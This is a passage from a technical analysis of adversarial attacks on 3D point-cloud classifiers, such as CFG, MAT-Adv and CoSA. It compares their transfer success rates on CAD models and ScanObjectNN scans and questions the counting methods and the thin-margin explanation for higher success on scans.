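Some of the apparent decreases probably come from different ways of counting. Pang and colleagues took several of their ModelNet40 results for older attacks from He and colleagues, who count every wrong label. The 8.4% for 3D-Adv against the multi-scale PointNet++ originally comes from the AdvPC experiments, where that network already mislabelled 8.5% of unaltered objects, so 3D-Adv had practically no effect on it. If the 7.5% on scans leaves out existing errors, it is a small increase. CFG's decreases are harder to dismiss, because Pang and colleagues measured both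 figures themselves and presumably counted the same way both times.

### Whether the success rates include existing errors

Pang and colleagues write that success rates rise on scans because "the target model performs poorly with the challenging real dataset". This may mean that the classifiers mislabel many scans before any attack, and that these errors count as successes. We can test this with 3D-Adv, as we did for Tang and colleagues' figures, because it hardly transfers at all. If existing errors counted, its success rate should not fall well below the target model's error rate on unaltered scans.

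The next table compares two percentages for each target model. The first is the lowest 3D-Adv success rate on scans across all source models at ε = 0.18. The second is the lowest error rate that Uy and colleagues measured for the same type of network on any variant of ScanObjectNN.

| Target model | Lowest 3D-Adv success rate | Lowest error rate without an attack (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 3.7 | 20.8 |
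| PointNet++ | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| DGCNN | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| PointCNN | 10.6 | 13.9 |

The attack success rates probably exclude errors that the networks already made, because all four are lower than the error rates without an attack. The difference is largest for PointNet, where the success rate is 3.7% and the error rate without an attack is 20.8%. If the 3.7% included existing errors, PointNet would have labelled at least 96.3% of the unaltered scans correctly, unless the attack also corrected some errors. PointNet is one of the oldest point-based networks, and the highest published score for any network on PB_T50_RS, the hardest variant, appears to be 96.18%. Corrections are also an unlikely explanation, because 3D-Adv would have had to correct more than four fifths of PointNet's mistakes without causing any new ones.

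The researchers could also have attacked only scans that the source model, single-scale PointNet++, labelled correctly, which would remove some of the difficult ones. In the 2019 tests, PointNet++ correctly labelled 84.3% of objects in the easiest variant, and PointNet 79.2%. Even if PointNet++ had been right about every object that PointNet got right, PointNet would still have mislabelled 6.0% of the selected objects (5.1 of every 84.3). On the other variants, this minimum is above 10%.

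The most likely explanation is that Pang and colleagues counted only objects that the target model had labelled correctly before the attack, or attacked only such objects. Their results on CAD models also fit this. They report a success rate of zero for 3D-Adv against PCT. If existing errors counted as successes, that would mean PCT made no mistakes. He and colleagues, who include existing errors, report that 3D-Adv clouds built on PointNet had a 7.5% success rate against PT, whereas Pang and colleagues report 0.2% for the same combination. Existing errors could account for most of that difference.

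Their ModelNet40 comparison would then mix two ways of counting and understate CFG's lead. PF-Attack's 24.8% against DGCNN includes errors that DGCNN makes without any attack. If DGCNN's clean error was 6.3%, as in the AdvPC experiments, PF-Attack changed the label of only about 20% of the objects that DGCNN had recognised, and CFG's lead is almost 20 points rather than 14.5.

Some of the very small success rates are also doubtful. The ModelNet40 results include rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, but an experiment on 250 objects cannot give either, because one object out of 250 is 0.4%. Leaving out objects that the target had already mislabelled makes the smallest possible nonzero rate larger still. The rates may be averages over several runs, the experiment may have used more objects than stated, or the figures may contain misprints.

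### Weak classifiers as an explanation

The increases against DGCNN and PCT do not depend on whether the researchers' success rates included scans that the networks mislabeled before the attack. For existing errors alone to raise CFG's success rate against DGCNN from 39.3% to 58.3%, DGCNN would have had to mislabel 31% of the unaltered scans, but its error rate on the hardest variant in tests by Uy and colleagues was 21.9%. PCT would have had to mislabel 48% of the unaltered scans to explain the rise from 30.4% to 63.6%. CFG therefore changes correct labels more often on scans than on CAD models, at least for these two networks at the smaller budget.

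"Performs poorly" could also mean that a weak classifier's correct answers are easier to overturn, since the correct class may outscore the runner-up by only a little. But accuracy by itself does not predict where CFG gains. In the 2019 tests, accuracy fell from ModelNet40 to the hardest scans by 12.8 points for PointNet++, 14.0 for PointCNN and 14.1 for DGCNN. With PointNet as the source model, CFG's success rate rises on scans by 18 points against PointCNN and 19 against DGCNN, but falls against both versions of PointNet++. An explanation based on weak classifiers would have to show why scans make DGCNN and PointCNN so much easier to fool when PointNet++ loses nearly as much accuracy.

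The two tests also use different objects. The ModelNet40 experiment covers ten of the 40 classes, while the scans come from a dataset with 15 classes. A classifier trained on the scans has fewer possible wrong labels, which should if anything make it harder to fool, though aeroplanes and bottles may be easier or harder to disguise than doors and pillows. Comparing only the classes that appear in both datasets could measure this, but Pang and colleagues report no results by class.

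Neither the paper nor its supplement specifies the ScanObjectNN variant, the number of scans attacked or the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered scans. The paper describes the dataset as 15,000 objects, which suggests one of the perturbed variants but does not confirm it. The missing accuracies matter most for Point-PN. Even 3D-Adv scores 27.3% against it on scans, and 46.3% when DGCNN is the source model, compared with 1.2% and 8.9% on CAD models. Point-PN may be unusually sensitive to small changes in scans, or the researchers may have trained it badly.

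Against PointNet, CFG succeeds every time on both datasets, but filtering out stray points first lowers its success rate to 62.9% on CAD models and 82.2% on scans. Its transfer results on scans are less certain than they look, because Tang and colleagues later reported a success rate of 51.5% for CFG from PointNet to DGCNN at the same budget, almost seven percentage points below the original figure.

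## The medial-axis attack and the thin-margin explanation

Pang and colleagues blamed weak classifiers for the higher success rates on scans but did not explain how the weakness would help an attacker. In *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that noisy and incomplete inputs reduce a classifier's decision margins, the amounts by which the correct class outscores the runner-up, so even a weak disturbance can change the label. They offer this as a caution about their own attack, MAT-Adv, which transferred better on scans than on CAD models at the smaller budget. The explanation is plausible for that budget but fits poorly with the results at the larger one.

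### Altering spheres instead of points

The medial axis transform describes a solid shape by the largest spheres that fit inside it. In a round table leg, these spheres lie along the centre line, and each is as wide as the leg. In the table top, they lie halfway between the upper and lower surfaces. Together the spheres fill the shape, so a list of their centres and radii is enough to rebuild it.

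MAT-Adv approximates each object with 128 spheres. An encoder selects sample points from the point cloud, computes features for them, and places each sphere's centre at a weighted average of these points. It estimates the radii from the distances between the sample points and their nearest centres. Each sphere also has a list of features that record detail the spheres alone would lose. A decoder then puts eight points on each sphere, 1,024 in total, and uses the features of nearby spheres to move the points towards the original surface.

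The attack alters the centres, radii and features together. If Θ stands for all of these numbers, Δ for the alteration and Dec for the decoder, the problem is:

minimise over Δ: L_mis(f, Dec(Θ + Δ), y) + λ₁ · Chamfer(P, Dec(Θ + Δ)) + λ₂ · ‖Δ‖

The last term penalises large changes to the spheres. Moving one sphere shifts a whole group of points, so the attack tends to bend or thicken a part of the object instead of scattering single points. Tang, Gao and colleagues expect such structural changes to depend less on the specifics of one network. On ShapeNet Part, a synthetic dataset with 16 categories, the attack transferred well only when it altered the features as well as the spheres.

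The attack uses dropout to limit overfitting to the source model. At every step, it switches off the changes to a random half of the spheres, so the changes to the other half have to fool the source model on their own. This resembles the random splitting in PF-Attack. With PointNet as the source model on ShapeNet Part, dropout raised the success rate against PointNet++ from 26.8% to 29.9% at ε = 0.18 and from 44.4% to 54.1% at ε = 0.45. The largest gain was against PointConv at ε = 0.45, where the rate rose from 20.9% to 40.8%.

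### Results on ModelNet10 and ScanObjectNN

The CAD models in this comparison come from ModelNet10, which has 908 test objects in ten classes: bathtub, bed, chair, desk, dresser, monitor, night stand, sofa, table and toilet. Seven of these classes also occur in ScanObjectNN, so the two sets of objects are fairly similar. The rates are not comparable with those on ModelNet40, where a classifier chooses among 40 labels.

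The table gives MAT-Adv's transfer success rates in per cent.

| Source model | Target model | ModelNet10, ε = 0.18 | ModelNet10, ε = 0.45 | Scans, ε = 0.18 | Scans, ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | PointNet++ | 24.96 | 47.47 | 49.91 | 50.95 |
| PointNet | DGCNN | 24.78 | 49.56 | 44.92 | 46.99 |
| PointNet | PointConv | 28.09 | 51.94 | 51.29 | 59.74 |
| PointNet++ | PointNet | 21.58 | 47.58 | 27.73 | 30.28 |
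| PointNet++ | DGCNN | 28.26 | 61.12 | 49.72 | 47.68 |
| PointNet++ | PointConv | 30.73 | 67.73 | 55.94 | 59.04 |
| DGCNN | PointNet | 24.13 | 75.22 | 22.72 | 23.41 |
| DGCNN | PointNet++ | 24.34 | 83.59 | 73.35 | 71.26 |
| DGCNN | PointConv | 40.75 | 73.13 | 67.99 | 68.69 |
| PointConv | PointNet | 13.89 | 35.90 | 10.50 | 11.53 |
| PointConv | PointNet++ | 22.14 | 56.17 | 39.76 | 40.62 |
| PointConv | DGCNN | 21.26 | 48.24 | 30.98 | 32.70 |

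At ε = 0.18, the attack succeeds more often on scans for ten of the twelve pairs, but at ε = 0.45 it succeeds less often on scans for ten of the twelve. The higher success on scans therefore depends on the budget, a dependence that Tang, Gao and colleagues do not discuss.

The researchers define the success rate over objects that the target model labelled correctly before the attack, but they seem to have used an uncropped variant of ScanObjectNN and divided by the whole test set. All 24 of AdvPC's transfer rates on scans are multiples of 1/581. For example, 27.71% is 161 of 581. *Backpropagation-free Network for 3D Test-time Adaptation* (2024) notes that ScanObjectNN has 581 test objects before random cropping increases the number.

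They cannot have counted every wrong label as a success, though. PointNet mislabelled at least a fifth of the scans without any attack in the 2019 benchmark tests, yet AOF clouds built on PointConv scored only 2.93% against it, or 17 of 581 scans. They may have counted every object whose label changed, whether or not the first label was right. A change from one wrong label to another would then count as a success, and this could happen more often with scans than with CAD models because classifiers mislabel more scans before any attack.

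MAT-Adv's advantage over earlier attacks is also smaller on scans than the researchers claim. The next table shows each attack's average success rate, in per cent, over the same twelve pairs.

| Attack | ModelNet10, ε = 0.18 | ModelNet10, ε = 0.45 | Scans, ε = 0.18 | Scans, ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPC | 11.3 | 12.4 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| AOF | 19.2 | 21.7 | 26.9 | 27.2 |
| PF-Attack | 23.9 | 32.1 | 45.3 | 48.4 |
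| MAT-Adv | 25.4 | 58.1 | 43.7 | 45.2 |

Tang, Gao and colleagues write that MAT-Adv beats all the older attacks on scans in nearly all configurations. But PF-Attack has a higher average than MAT-Adv at both budgets, mainly because it does much better against PointNet. PF-Attack's rates on scans mostly do not fit the 1/581 pattern, so the researchers may have tested it on a different selection of objects.

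### The margin of a locally linear classifier

A simple model shows how small margins would help an attacker. Let m be the target model's decision margin on an object, and suppose that m changes linearly with the coordinates for small displacements:

m(P + δ) ≈ m(P) + Σ over i of g_i · δ_i

The sum covers all 3,072 coordinates, and g_i measures how fast the margin changes with coordinate i. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, the attacker lowers the margin most by moving each one the full distance in the direction that reduces it. The margin then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of all g_i, which is called the L1 norm of the gradient and written ‖g‖₁. The smallest shift that brings the margin to zero is therefore:

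ε* = m / ‖g‖₁

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) uses the same approximation to train networks whose decision boundaries lie farther from the training examples. For an input with two coordinates, a gradient of (3, −1) and a margin of 0.4, the smallest shift per coordinate that flips the prediction is 0.4/(3 + 1) = 0.1. Lowering the first coordinate by 0.1 reduces the margin by 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 removes the remaining 0.1.

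In a transfer attack, the directions come from the source model. If the source model's gradient is (1, 2), the attacker lowers both coordinates. Lowering the first by ε reduces the target's margin by 3ε, but lowering the second by ε raises it by ε. The net reduction is 2ε, so the attacker needs a shift of 0.2 instead of 0.1. If the two models' gradients differ more in direction, the shift can even increase the target's margin.

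*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) tested how much this agreement matters. For classifiers of handwritten digits, it found that the better the gradients of the source and target models aligned, the more similar the alterations that attacks produced on the two models. Transfer also depended on the size of the target model's gradients. Higher success on scans could therefore come from larger gradients or better agreement between networks, as well as from smaller margins. Tang, Gao and colleagues report none of these quantities.

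Suppose, as an invented example, that a transferred alteration lowers the target's margin by 0.3 on every object. If the margins on CAD models are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the alteration flips the 15% of objects with margins below 0.3. If the margins on scans are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, it flips 37.5% of them. The attack is equally strong in both cases, but its success rate is two and a half times as high on scans because their margins are smaller.

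### Why a larger budget barely helps on scans

In the same example, raising the budget from ε = 0.18 to ε = 0.45 multiplies the allowed shift by 2.5. An attack that used all of it would lower the margin by 0.75 instead of 0.3, flipping 37.5% of the CAD models and almost 94% of the scans. MAT-Adv's results from PointNet to PointNet++ look quite different. The success rate rises from 24.96% to 47.47% on CAD models, but only from 49.91% to 50.95% on scans, or by about six objects out of 581.

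A different distribution of margins could also produce this result. If half of the scans had margins below 0.3 and the other half had margins above 0.75, both budgets would flip half of them. The scans would then be a mix of fragile and robust ones, rather than having small margins in general. Disagreement between the networks' gradients would have a similar effect, because on scans where an alteration built on PointNet raises PointNet++'s margin, enlarging the alteration does not help the attacker.

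The attacks may also leave much of the larger budget unused, since their loss penalizes large displacements even within the budget. *Topo-ADV* (2026) shows examples of attacks on PointNet with ModelNet40 in which raising ε hardly changed the altered clouds and the wrong labels stayed the same. In the comparison by Tang, Liu and colleagues, AdvPC's success rate from PointNet to DGCNN rose only from 22.4% to 22.6% on ModelNet40 and stayed at 36.4% on scans. Raising the budget therefore often makes little difference on both kinds of data, and MAT-Adv's large gain on CAD models is the exception.

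Part of that gain probably comes from the penalty weights. Tang, Gao and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 0.1 at ε = 0.18, but used weights ten times smaller, 1 and 0.01, at the larger budget of ε = 0.45. Their formula contains no hard limit on displacement. Displacement is also not straightforward to measure, because the decoder generates new points that do not correspond one to one with the original points.

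On scans, the weaker penalties may have made little difference because the attack already fooled its source model almost every time. With PointNet as both source and target at ε = 0.18, MAT-Adv succeeded on 99.83% of scans but only 81.57% of CAD models. An attack that stops, or nearly stops, once it has fooled the source model would gain little from weaker penalties. But this cannot be the whole reason, because the success rate on CAD models rose even when the attack already fooled its source model almost every time. With DGCNN as the source, the attack fooled DGCNN on 97.14% of CAD models at the smaller budget, and its success rate against PointNet++ still rose from 24.34% to 83.59% at the larger budget.

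The decoder is another possible cause. Even when the attack changes nothing, the decoder returns a rebuilt cloud instead of the original. A scan often shows only one side of an object, so the spheres inside it are partly guesswork, and the rebuilt cloud may lie far from the scanned surface. If rebuilding alone changes some labels, it does so at either budget. Tang, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the spheres can be unreliable for thin parts and complex shapes. They tested rebuilding without an attack only on ShapeNet Part, where accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points with eight points per sphere.

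The transfer results limit how much of the attack's success the decoder can explain. Rebuilding an object has the same effect on a target model whichever source model the attacker uses, so the lowest success rate against that target across source models is roughly an upper bound on the errors due to rebuilding alone. On scans at ε = 0.18, that bound is 10.5% for PointNet, 31.0% for DGCNN, 39.8% for PointNet++ and 51.3% for PointConv. Rebuilding could therefore account for much of the success against the last three networks, but little of it against PointNet. Running the decoder on unaltered scans would measure these errors directly.

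### From DGCNN to PointNet

The largest contradiction of the thin-margin explanation comes from adversarial clouds built on DGCNN. At ε = 0.45, they fool PointNet on 75.22% of CAD models but only 23.41% of scans. They fool PointNet++ on 71.26% of the same scans. PointNet usually has the lowest accuracy of these networks on scans, so if low accuracy went with small margins, it should be one of the easiest to fool.

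An attacker with access to PointNet's gradients can change its labels on scans without much difficulty, as MAT-Adv's 99.83% success rate shows. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) used a much smaller budget of 0.05 against a PointNet trained on adversarial examples, and the model's accuracy on ScanObjectNN still fell from 75.2% to 16.8%. Most scans therefore lie close to one of PointNet's decision boundaries, and alterations built on DGCNN probably fail against PointNet because they point in the wrong directions. In the linear model, this corresponds to a difference in gradients rather than margins.

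PointNet's design may explain this. An attack can disturb the links between neighbouring points, on which DGCNN relies, without moving the points that supply PointNet's maxima. Tests with random noise are consistent with this explanation. *Sample-adaptive Augmentation for Point Cloud Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions* (2023) describes a test set made from PB_T50_RS by adding jitter and six other kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. On a test set of this kind, *Target-Guided Adversarial Point Cloud Transformer Towards Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions* (2024) reports error rates relative to DGCNN's, which are set to 100. Under jitter, PointNet's relative error is 88.4 and PointNet++'s is 110.3, but PointNet's average over all seven corruptions is 132.8.

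The design cannot protect PointNet completely, because PF-Attack clouds built on DGCNN fool it on 41.2% of scans at ε = 0.18 and 45.9% at ε = 0.45. On CAD models, MAT-Adv transfers easily from DGCNN to PointNet once the penalties are weak. Why it loses this advantage on scans remains unexplained.

### Random displacements as a control

Random displacements of the same size would be a useful control here, and a cross-dataset test would need them too. In the linear model, random displacements mostly cancel out. If all 3,072 coordinates matter equally, a shift of ε in random directions typically changes the margin by only about 1/√3,072, or 1/55, as much as the worst possible shift. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) derives this square-root rule for classifiers with fairly flat decision boundaries, and *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) obtains a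 similar rule for those two types of noise.

*Robustness of classifiers* also covers disturbances that are mostly random. If an attacker can choose the worst direction within a random 1% of the dimensions, the factor falls from 55 to about 10. A transferred alteration may therefore be far from ideal for the target model and still do much more damage than random noise of the same size. If random displacements flipped nearly as many scans as the attack did, the attack's choice of directions would contribute little to its success, but if they flipped few, small margins alone would not explain that success.

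*Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022) includes a random-displacement control for networks that divide space into small cubes, and tests it on both ModelNet40 and scanned street scenes from the SemanticKITTI dataset. At four increasing budgets, random displacements lowered accuracy on ModelNet40 to 85.7%, 79.1%, 41.7% and 6.5%. A standard gradient attack on the same network lowered it to 83.1%, 64.1%, 25.9% and 3.8%. Random movement did almost as much damage as the attack at the largest budget, so a high success rate at a large budget is weak evidence of an effective attack without this comparison.

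*Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* used both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, but it randomised which points the attacker moves, not the directions in which they move. Random selection needed roughly ten times as many points as the paper's own method and still succeeded less often.

No published study appears to have compared transferred alterations with random displacements of equal size on both datasets. The nearest evidence comes from tests of ordinary sensor noise. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022) introduced ModelNet40-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to the ModelNet40 test set. *Backpropagation-free Network for 3D Test-time Adaptation* reports error rates at the highest severity for ModelNet40-C and for a similar set made from scans without background. For each set,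 it used networks trained on clean data of the same kind.

These error rates include objects the networks would have mislabelled anyway, and there is no clean error rate to subtract. The error rate after a local increase in point density, one of the mildest corruptions, can serve as a rough substitute. All figures in the table are error rates in per cent.

| Network | ModelNet40, denser points | ModelNet40, Gaussian noise | Scans, denser points | Scans, Gaussian noise |
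|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 10.5 | 18.7 | 22.9 | 40.6 |
| DGCNN | 16.6 | 28.2 | 19.6 | 49.9 |
| CurveNet | 10.9 | 17.4 | 31.2 | 52.3 |

By this estimate, PointNet loses about 9% of its correct labels to Gaussian noise on CAD models and 23% on scans. DGCNN loses 14% and 38%, and CurveNet loses 7% and 31%. This supports the view that labels on scans are easier to overturn, provided the noise was equally strong on both datasets. However, uniform noise caused fewer errors than Gaussian noise for all three networks on ModelNet40 but more on scans, so the strength of the noise relative to the objects may have differed between the datasets.

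In *3DeformRS*, Pérez, Pérez and colleagues (2022) measured something closer to the margin itself. They gave a network many noisy copies of each object and used the most common answer as the label. A more lopsided vote let them certify a larger displacement as harmless. For PointNet under Gaussian noise, the average certified radius was 0.09 on ModelNet40, where accuracy was 85.9%, and 0.10 on scans without background, where accuracy was 71.4%. Lower accuracy on scans evidently does not have to come with smaller margins.

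Of the four networks Pérez and colleagues tested on scans, PointNet had the largest certified radius under Gaussian noise, which may partly explain why it resists adversarial clouds built on DGCNN. CurveNet's certified accuracy, by contrast, fell markedly from CAD models to scans. But the radii cover only tiny displacements. Each radius limits the L2 norm of all the displacements in a cloud taken together, so a radius of 0.10 spread evenly over 1,024 points allows each point to move by about 0.003. Pérez and colleagues also used rotated objects to train PointNet on ModelNet40 but not on scans, so the two versions of PointNet differ in more than their data.

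A more direct test would be to measure each object's clean margin before the attack and compare success rates on scans and CAD models with similar margins. If small margins explain the difference in success rates between the datasets, that difference should largely disappear among objects with similar margins. No published experiment on transferred point-cloud attacks appears to include this comparison.

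The researchers would first have to put the margins on a common scale, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes its margins ten times larger without changing any label. Dividing each margin by the L1 norm of its gradient removes this effect and estimates the smallest shift that would flip the label, in the same units as the budget.

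## Eight earlier attacks and one new one compared on both datasets

The MAT-Adv results on scans cover four attacks and four fairly old networks. In January 2026, Tang, Liu and colleagues published a broader comparison alongside their own attack, CoSA (Compact Subspace Attack). It gives success rates for nine attacks on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, using PointNet, DGCNN, PCT and PointMamba as both sources and targets. Eight of the nine attacks transfer better on scans on average, but the size of the improvement varies widely, and the attacks rank differently on the two datasets. Some of the figures match earlier papers to the decimal and others contradict them, so the smaller differences mean little.

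### How CoSA alters an object

Most attacks search for a displacement of every point. CoSA instead describes the object as a mixture of typical members of its class and alters those members. Like AdvPC and ShapeAdv, it uses an autoencoder, which in CoSA turns each cloud into a code z of 384 numbers. Tang, Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoder only to rebuild clouds, and the attack leaves it unchanged.

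For each class, they group the codes of its members with an algorithm called k-means. It starts with a few centres, assigns every code to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its codes, and repeats. CoSA uses five centres per class, which are the prototypes. If the columns of a matrix D are the five prototypes, the attack describes an object by the five weights α that solve this problem:

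minimise over α: ‖z − Dα‖² + 0.1 · Σ over j of |α_j|

The first term makes the mixture Dα resemble the object's code. The second term is a penalty that sets small weights to exactly zero, which is why the result is called a sparse code. Suppose codes had only three numbers and the prototypes were (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An object with the code (0.7, 0.3, 0.04) would get the weights 0.65, 0.25 and 0, because the penalty subtracts 0.05 from each weight and sets any weight smaller than 0.05 to zero.

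The attack keeps these weights fixed and moves the prototypes:

z′ = (D + UΓ)α

U contains three directions in the space of codes, and Γ specifies how far each prototype moves along each one. The alteration is called "low-rank" because all five prototypes share these directions. Over 2,000 steps, the attack adjusts U and Γ so that the decoded cloud fools the source model, while penalizing the sum of the Chamfer distance and a tenth of the Hausdorff distance. Two smaller penalties limit Γ and keep the three directions perpendicular. At the end, the attack trims any displacement that exceeds the budget. Tang, Liu and colleagues expect such coordinated changes to exploit structure that networks share, whereas an unconstrained search would exploit the quirks of the source model.

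The low-rank condition restricts the attack less than it seems to. For a single object, the code changes by a single vector, UΓα, which can point in any direction if U is free to vary. The condition would be a real restriction if many objects had to share the same U. The paper calls the subspace shared, but its description of the optimisation suggests that the attack fits U separately to each object.

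### Prototypes and transfer

Tang, Liu and colleagues removed the two components in turn. The table gives the results, in per cent, on ModelNet40 with PointNet as the source model and ε = 0.18.

| Prototypes | Low-rank alteration | DGCNN | PCT | PointMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 27.4 | 18.5 | 23.6 |
| no | yes | 32.2 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
| yes | no | 52.3 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| yes | yes | 55.1 | 48.8 | 62.7 |

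The prototypes alone raise the average over the three targets from 23.2% to 52.5%. Adding the low-rank condition raises it only three more points, to 55.5%, as one would expect if the condition hardly restricts the attack. Replacing the autoencoder with PointFlow lowers the average to 53.1%, so the choice of autoencoder also matters little. The researchers ran these tests only on CAD models.

The prototypes may help because rebuilding an object from them already changes it, rather than because of shared structure. CoSA describes each object with only five weights, so the mixture may differ noticeably from the original before the attack moves anything. The autoencoder alone rebuilds ModelNet40 objects with an average Chamfer distance of 0.00066, more than a third of the 0.00175 between CoSA's altered clouds and the originals. Some target models may therefore be reacting to the rebuilding.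 MAT-Adv's low success rates against PointNet showed that rebuilding could explain little of its success there. CoSA's results don't allow the same inference, because its lowest success rate on CAD models, from PointMamba to PCT, is 33.2%. Decoding the mixture with unmoved prototypes and counting the changed labels would measure the effect of rebuilding, but the paper reports no such test.

### Averages over twelve pairs

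Four networks form twelve pairs of different source and target models. The next table gives each attack's average success rate, in percent, over these pairs at ε = 0.18, calculated from the figures that Tang, Liu and colleagues report.

| Attack | CAD models | Scans | Rank on CAD models | Rank on scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSA | 51.0 | 68.7 | 1 | 1 |
| CFG | 36.5 | 59.9 | 2 | 2 |
| PF-Attack | 30.8 | 51.9 | 3 | 3 |
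| MAT-Adv | 29.7 | 50.4 | 4 | 4 |
| AOF | 29.7 | 41.6 | 5 | 6 |
| AdvPC | 22.5 | 41.3 | 6 | 7 |
| ShapeAdv | 20.9 | 17.5 | 7 | 8 |
| KNN | 16.3 | 48.9 | 8 | 5 |
| 3D-Adv | 3.0 | 13.6 | 9 | 9 |

Only KNN changes position relative to the other attacks between the two datasets. The other eight are in the same order on both, although MAT-Adv leads AOF on CAD models by less than a tenth of a point. CoSA has the highest rate on all twelve pairs on scans and on eleven of the twelve on CAD models. The exception is PCT to PointMamba, where CFG scores 75.6% and CoSA 74.3%.

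CoSA's average lead over CFG shrinks from 14.5 points on CAD models to 8.8 on scans. Most of the difference comes from CFG's results with PointMamba as the source model, which range from 10.4% to 12.5% on CAD models and from 54.1% to 71.2% on scans. Across the other nine pairs, CoSA leads by 9.9 points on CAD models and 8.9 on scans.

For a single pair of networks, ModelNet40 is a less reliable guide. From PointNet to DGCNN, KNN rises from eighth place to third, with 49.3% instead of 6.0%. ShapeAdv drops from sixth to eighth, with 20.4% instead of 23.5%. Spearman's rank correlation summarises such changes in one number, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For nine attacks whose ranks differ by d₁ to d₉, it is:

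ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d_i² / (9 · (9² − 1))

KNN moves five places between the two rankings, which adds 25 to the sum of squared rank differences. ShapeAdv moves two places and adds 4. MAT-Adv, AOF and PF-Attack each move one place because KNN overtakes them, and each adds 1. The total is 32, which gives a Spearman's ρ of about 0.73. Without KNN, ρ rises to 0.98.

The same calculation gives 0.92 from PCT to PointMamba but only 0.02 from PointMamba to PCT. In the latter case, MAT-Adv ranks second on CAD models and seventh on scans, while CFG ranks seventh on CAD models and second on scans. Chance probably plays some part, because four of the attacks score between 17.2% and 20.6% on CAD models in this case, and small changes would reorder them. But CFG's rise from 10.5% to 71.2% is far too large to explain this way. An attacker who used ModelNet40 results to choose a method for scans would have done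 well with CoSA for every pair, but would often have chosen the wrong second-best attack.

### Why KNN might gain so much

KNN's average rises by about 33 points, the largest gain of any attack. Its success rate from PointNet to DGCNN rises from 6.0% to 49.3%, but the two figures come from different experiments. The 6.0% is an older result that Hamdi and colleagues measured on 250 objects. This is unlikely to explain the rise, because KNN also rises from 6.9% to 54.4% against PCT and from 5.6% to 45.2% against PointMamba, neither of which Hamdi and colleagues tested. Tang, Gao and colleagues, who introduced MAT-Adv, measured a similarly low 7.16% from PointNet to DGCNN on ModelNet10.

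Tang, Liu and colleagues do not discuss the increase, and any explanation is conjecture. KNN's penalty, which discourages large gaps between a point and its nearest neighbours, may be weaker on scans. On a clean CAD surface, a point that moves off the surface soon has an unusually large gap around it. On a scan the gaps are already uneven, so the attack may be able to move points farther for the same penalty. If so, the altered scans would show larger displacements than the altered CAD models, but the paper reports displacements only for CAD models.

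Another possibility is that KNN's alterations act partly like ordinary sensor noise. On CAD models, KNN's Chamfer distance is about a quarter of CoSA's, while its Hausdorff distance is twice as large. So most points stay close to the surface and a few end up far from it, like stray points in a poor scan. In most of the tests described earlier, noise overturns more correct labels on scans than on CAD models. PointNet is comparatively robust to jitter, and KNN clouds built on PCT and PointMamba fool it on only 11.6% and 12.8% of scans. But those built on DGCNN fool it on 40.9%, which noise alone would not explain.

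The attack's settings could matter too. In the experiments by Hamdi and colleagues, the loss keeps driving changes to the input until the chosen wrong class outscores all others by a fixed amount κ, set to 15 for KNN. If networks trained on scans produce smaller differences between scores, the attack would have to move each scan farther past the boundary to reach that lead, which would tend to improve transfer. However, Hamdi and colleagues used a larger κ of 30 for 3D-Adv, which reaches only 9.0% from PointNet to DGCNN on scans. Tang, Liu and colleagues do not list the settings they used for the older attacks.

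Neither Pang and colleagues nor Tang, Gao and colleagues included KNN in their tests on scans. The largest change in the ranking therefore comes from a single set of experiments. A second laboratory could check it quickly, since KNN needs only about ten seconds per object.

### Attacks that do worse on scans

In 25 of the 108 comparisons at ε = 0.18 (nine attacks on twelve pairs), the success rate is lower on scans than on CAD models. Twelve of these are ShapeAdv's, which does worse on scans for every pair. The drops are small, at most 4.4 points, but their consistency is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the thin-margin explanation. Smaller margins would help every attack, so if that explanation holds, ShapeAdv's alterations would have to be weaker on scans or point in less useful directions.

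Searching in an autoencoder's code cannot be the whole reason, because CoSA does that too and gains almost 18 points. Without its prototypes and low-rank condition, CoSA is quite similar to ShapeAdv and has similar transfer rates from PointNet on CAD models. The prototypes may keep CoSA effective on scans, but nobody has tested it there without them. ShapeAdv's 24 transfer rates are also oddly uniform, ranging only from 14.2% to 24.9% across all source and target networks, while KNN's range from 5.6% to 69.1%.

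The remaining thirteen falls depend mostly on the target model, with ten against PointMamba and three against PointNet. The largest is AOF's, from 63.3% to 48.0%, with DGCNN as the source and PointMamba as the target. With PCT as the source and PointMamba as the target, PF-Attack drops from 68.7% to 53.6% and CFG from 75.6% to 61.1%. The target matters more than the type of alteration. Liu and colleagues designed AOF to deform an object's overall shape instead of producing stray points, and its success rate from DGCNN to PCT nearly doubles on scans, from 29.7% to 58.1%. Its fall against PointMamba therefore can't be explained just by networks trained on cropped, incomplete scans tolerating such deformation better.

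The next table shows averages over all nine attacks and the three possible source models for each target, again in per cent at ε = 0.18.

| Target model | CAD models | Scans |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 18.0 | 32.0 |
| DGCNN | 25.7 | 45.5 |
| PCT | 21.0 | 53.2 |
| PointMamba | 42.1 | 44.3 |

PointMamba is by far the easiest network to fool on CAD models, and it is hardly any easier to fool on scans. PCT is the second hardest to fool on CAD models but the easiest on scans. If a general loss of margin on scans explains these results, it must affect PCT severely and PointMamba barely at all. Tang, Liu and colleagues report neither margins nor clean accuracy for any of these networks, so their results cannot show whether it does.

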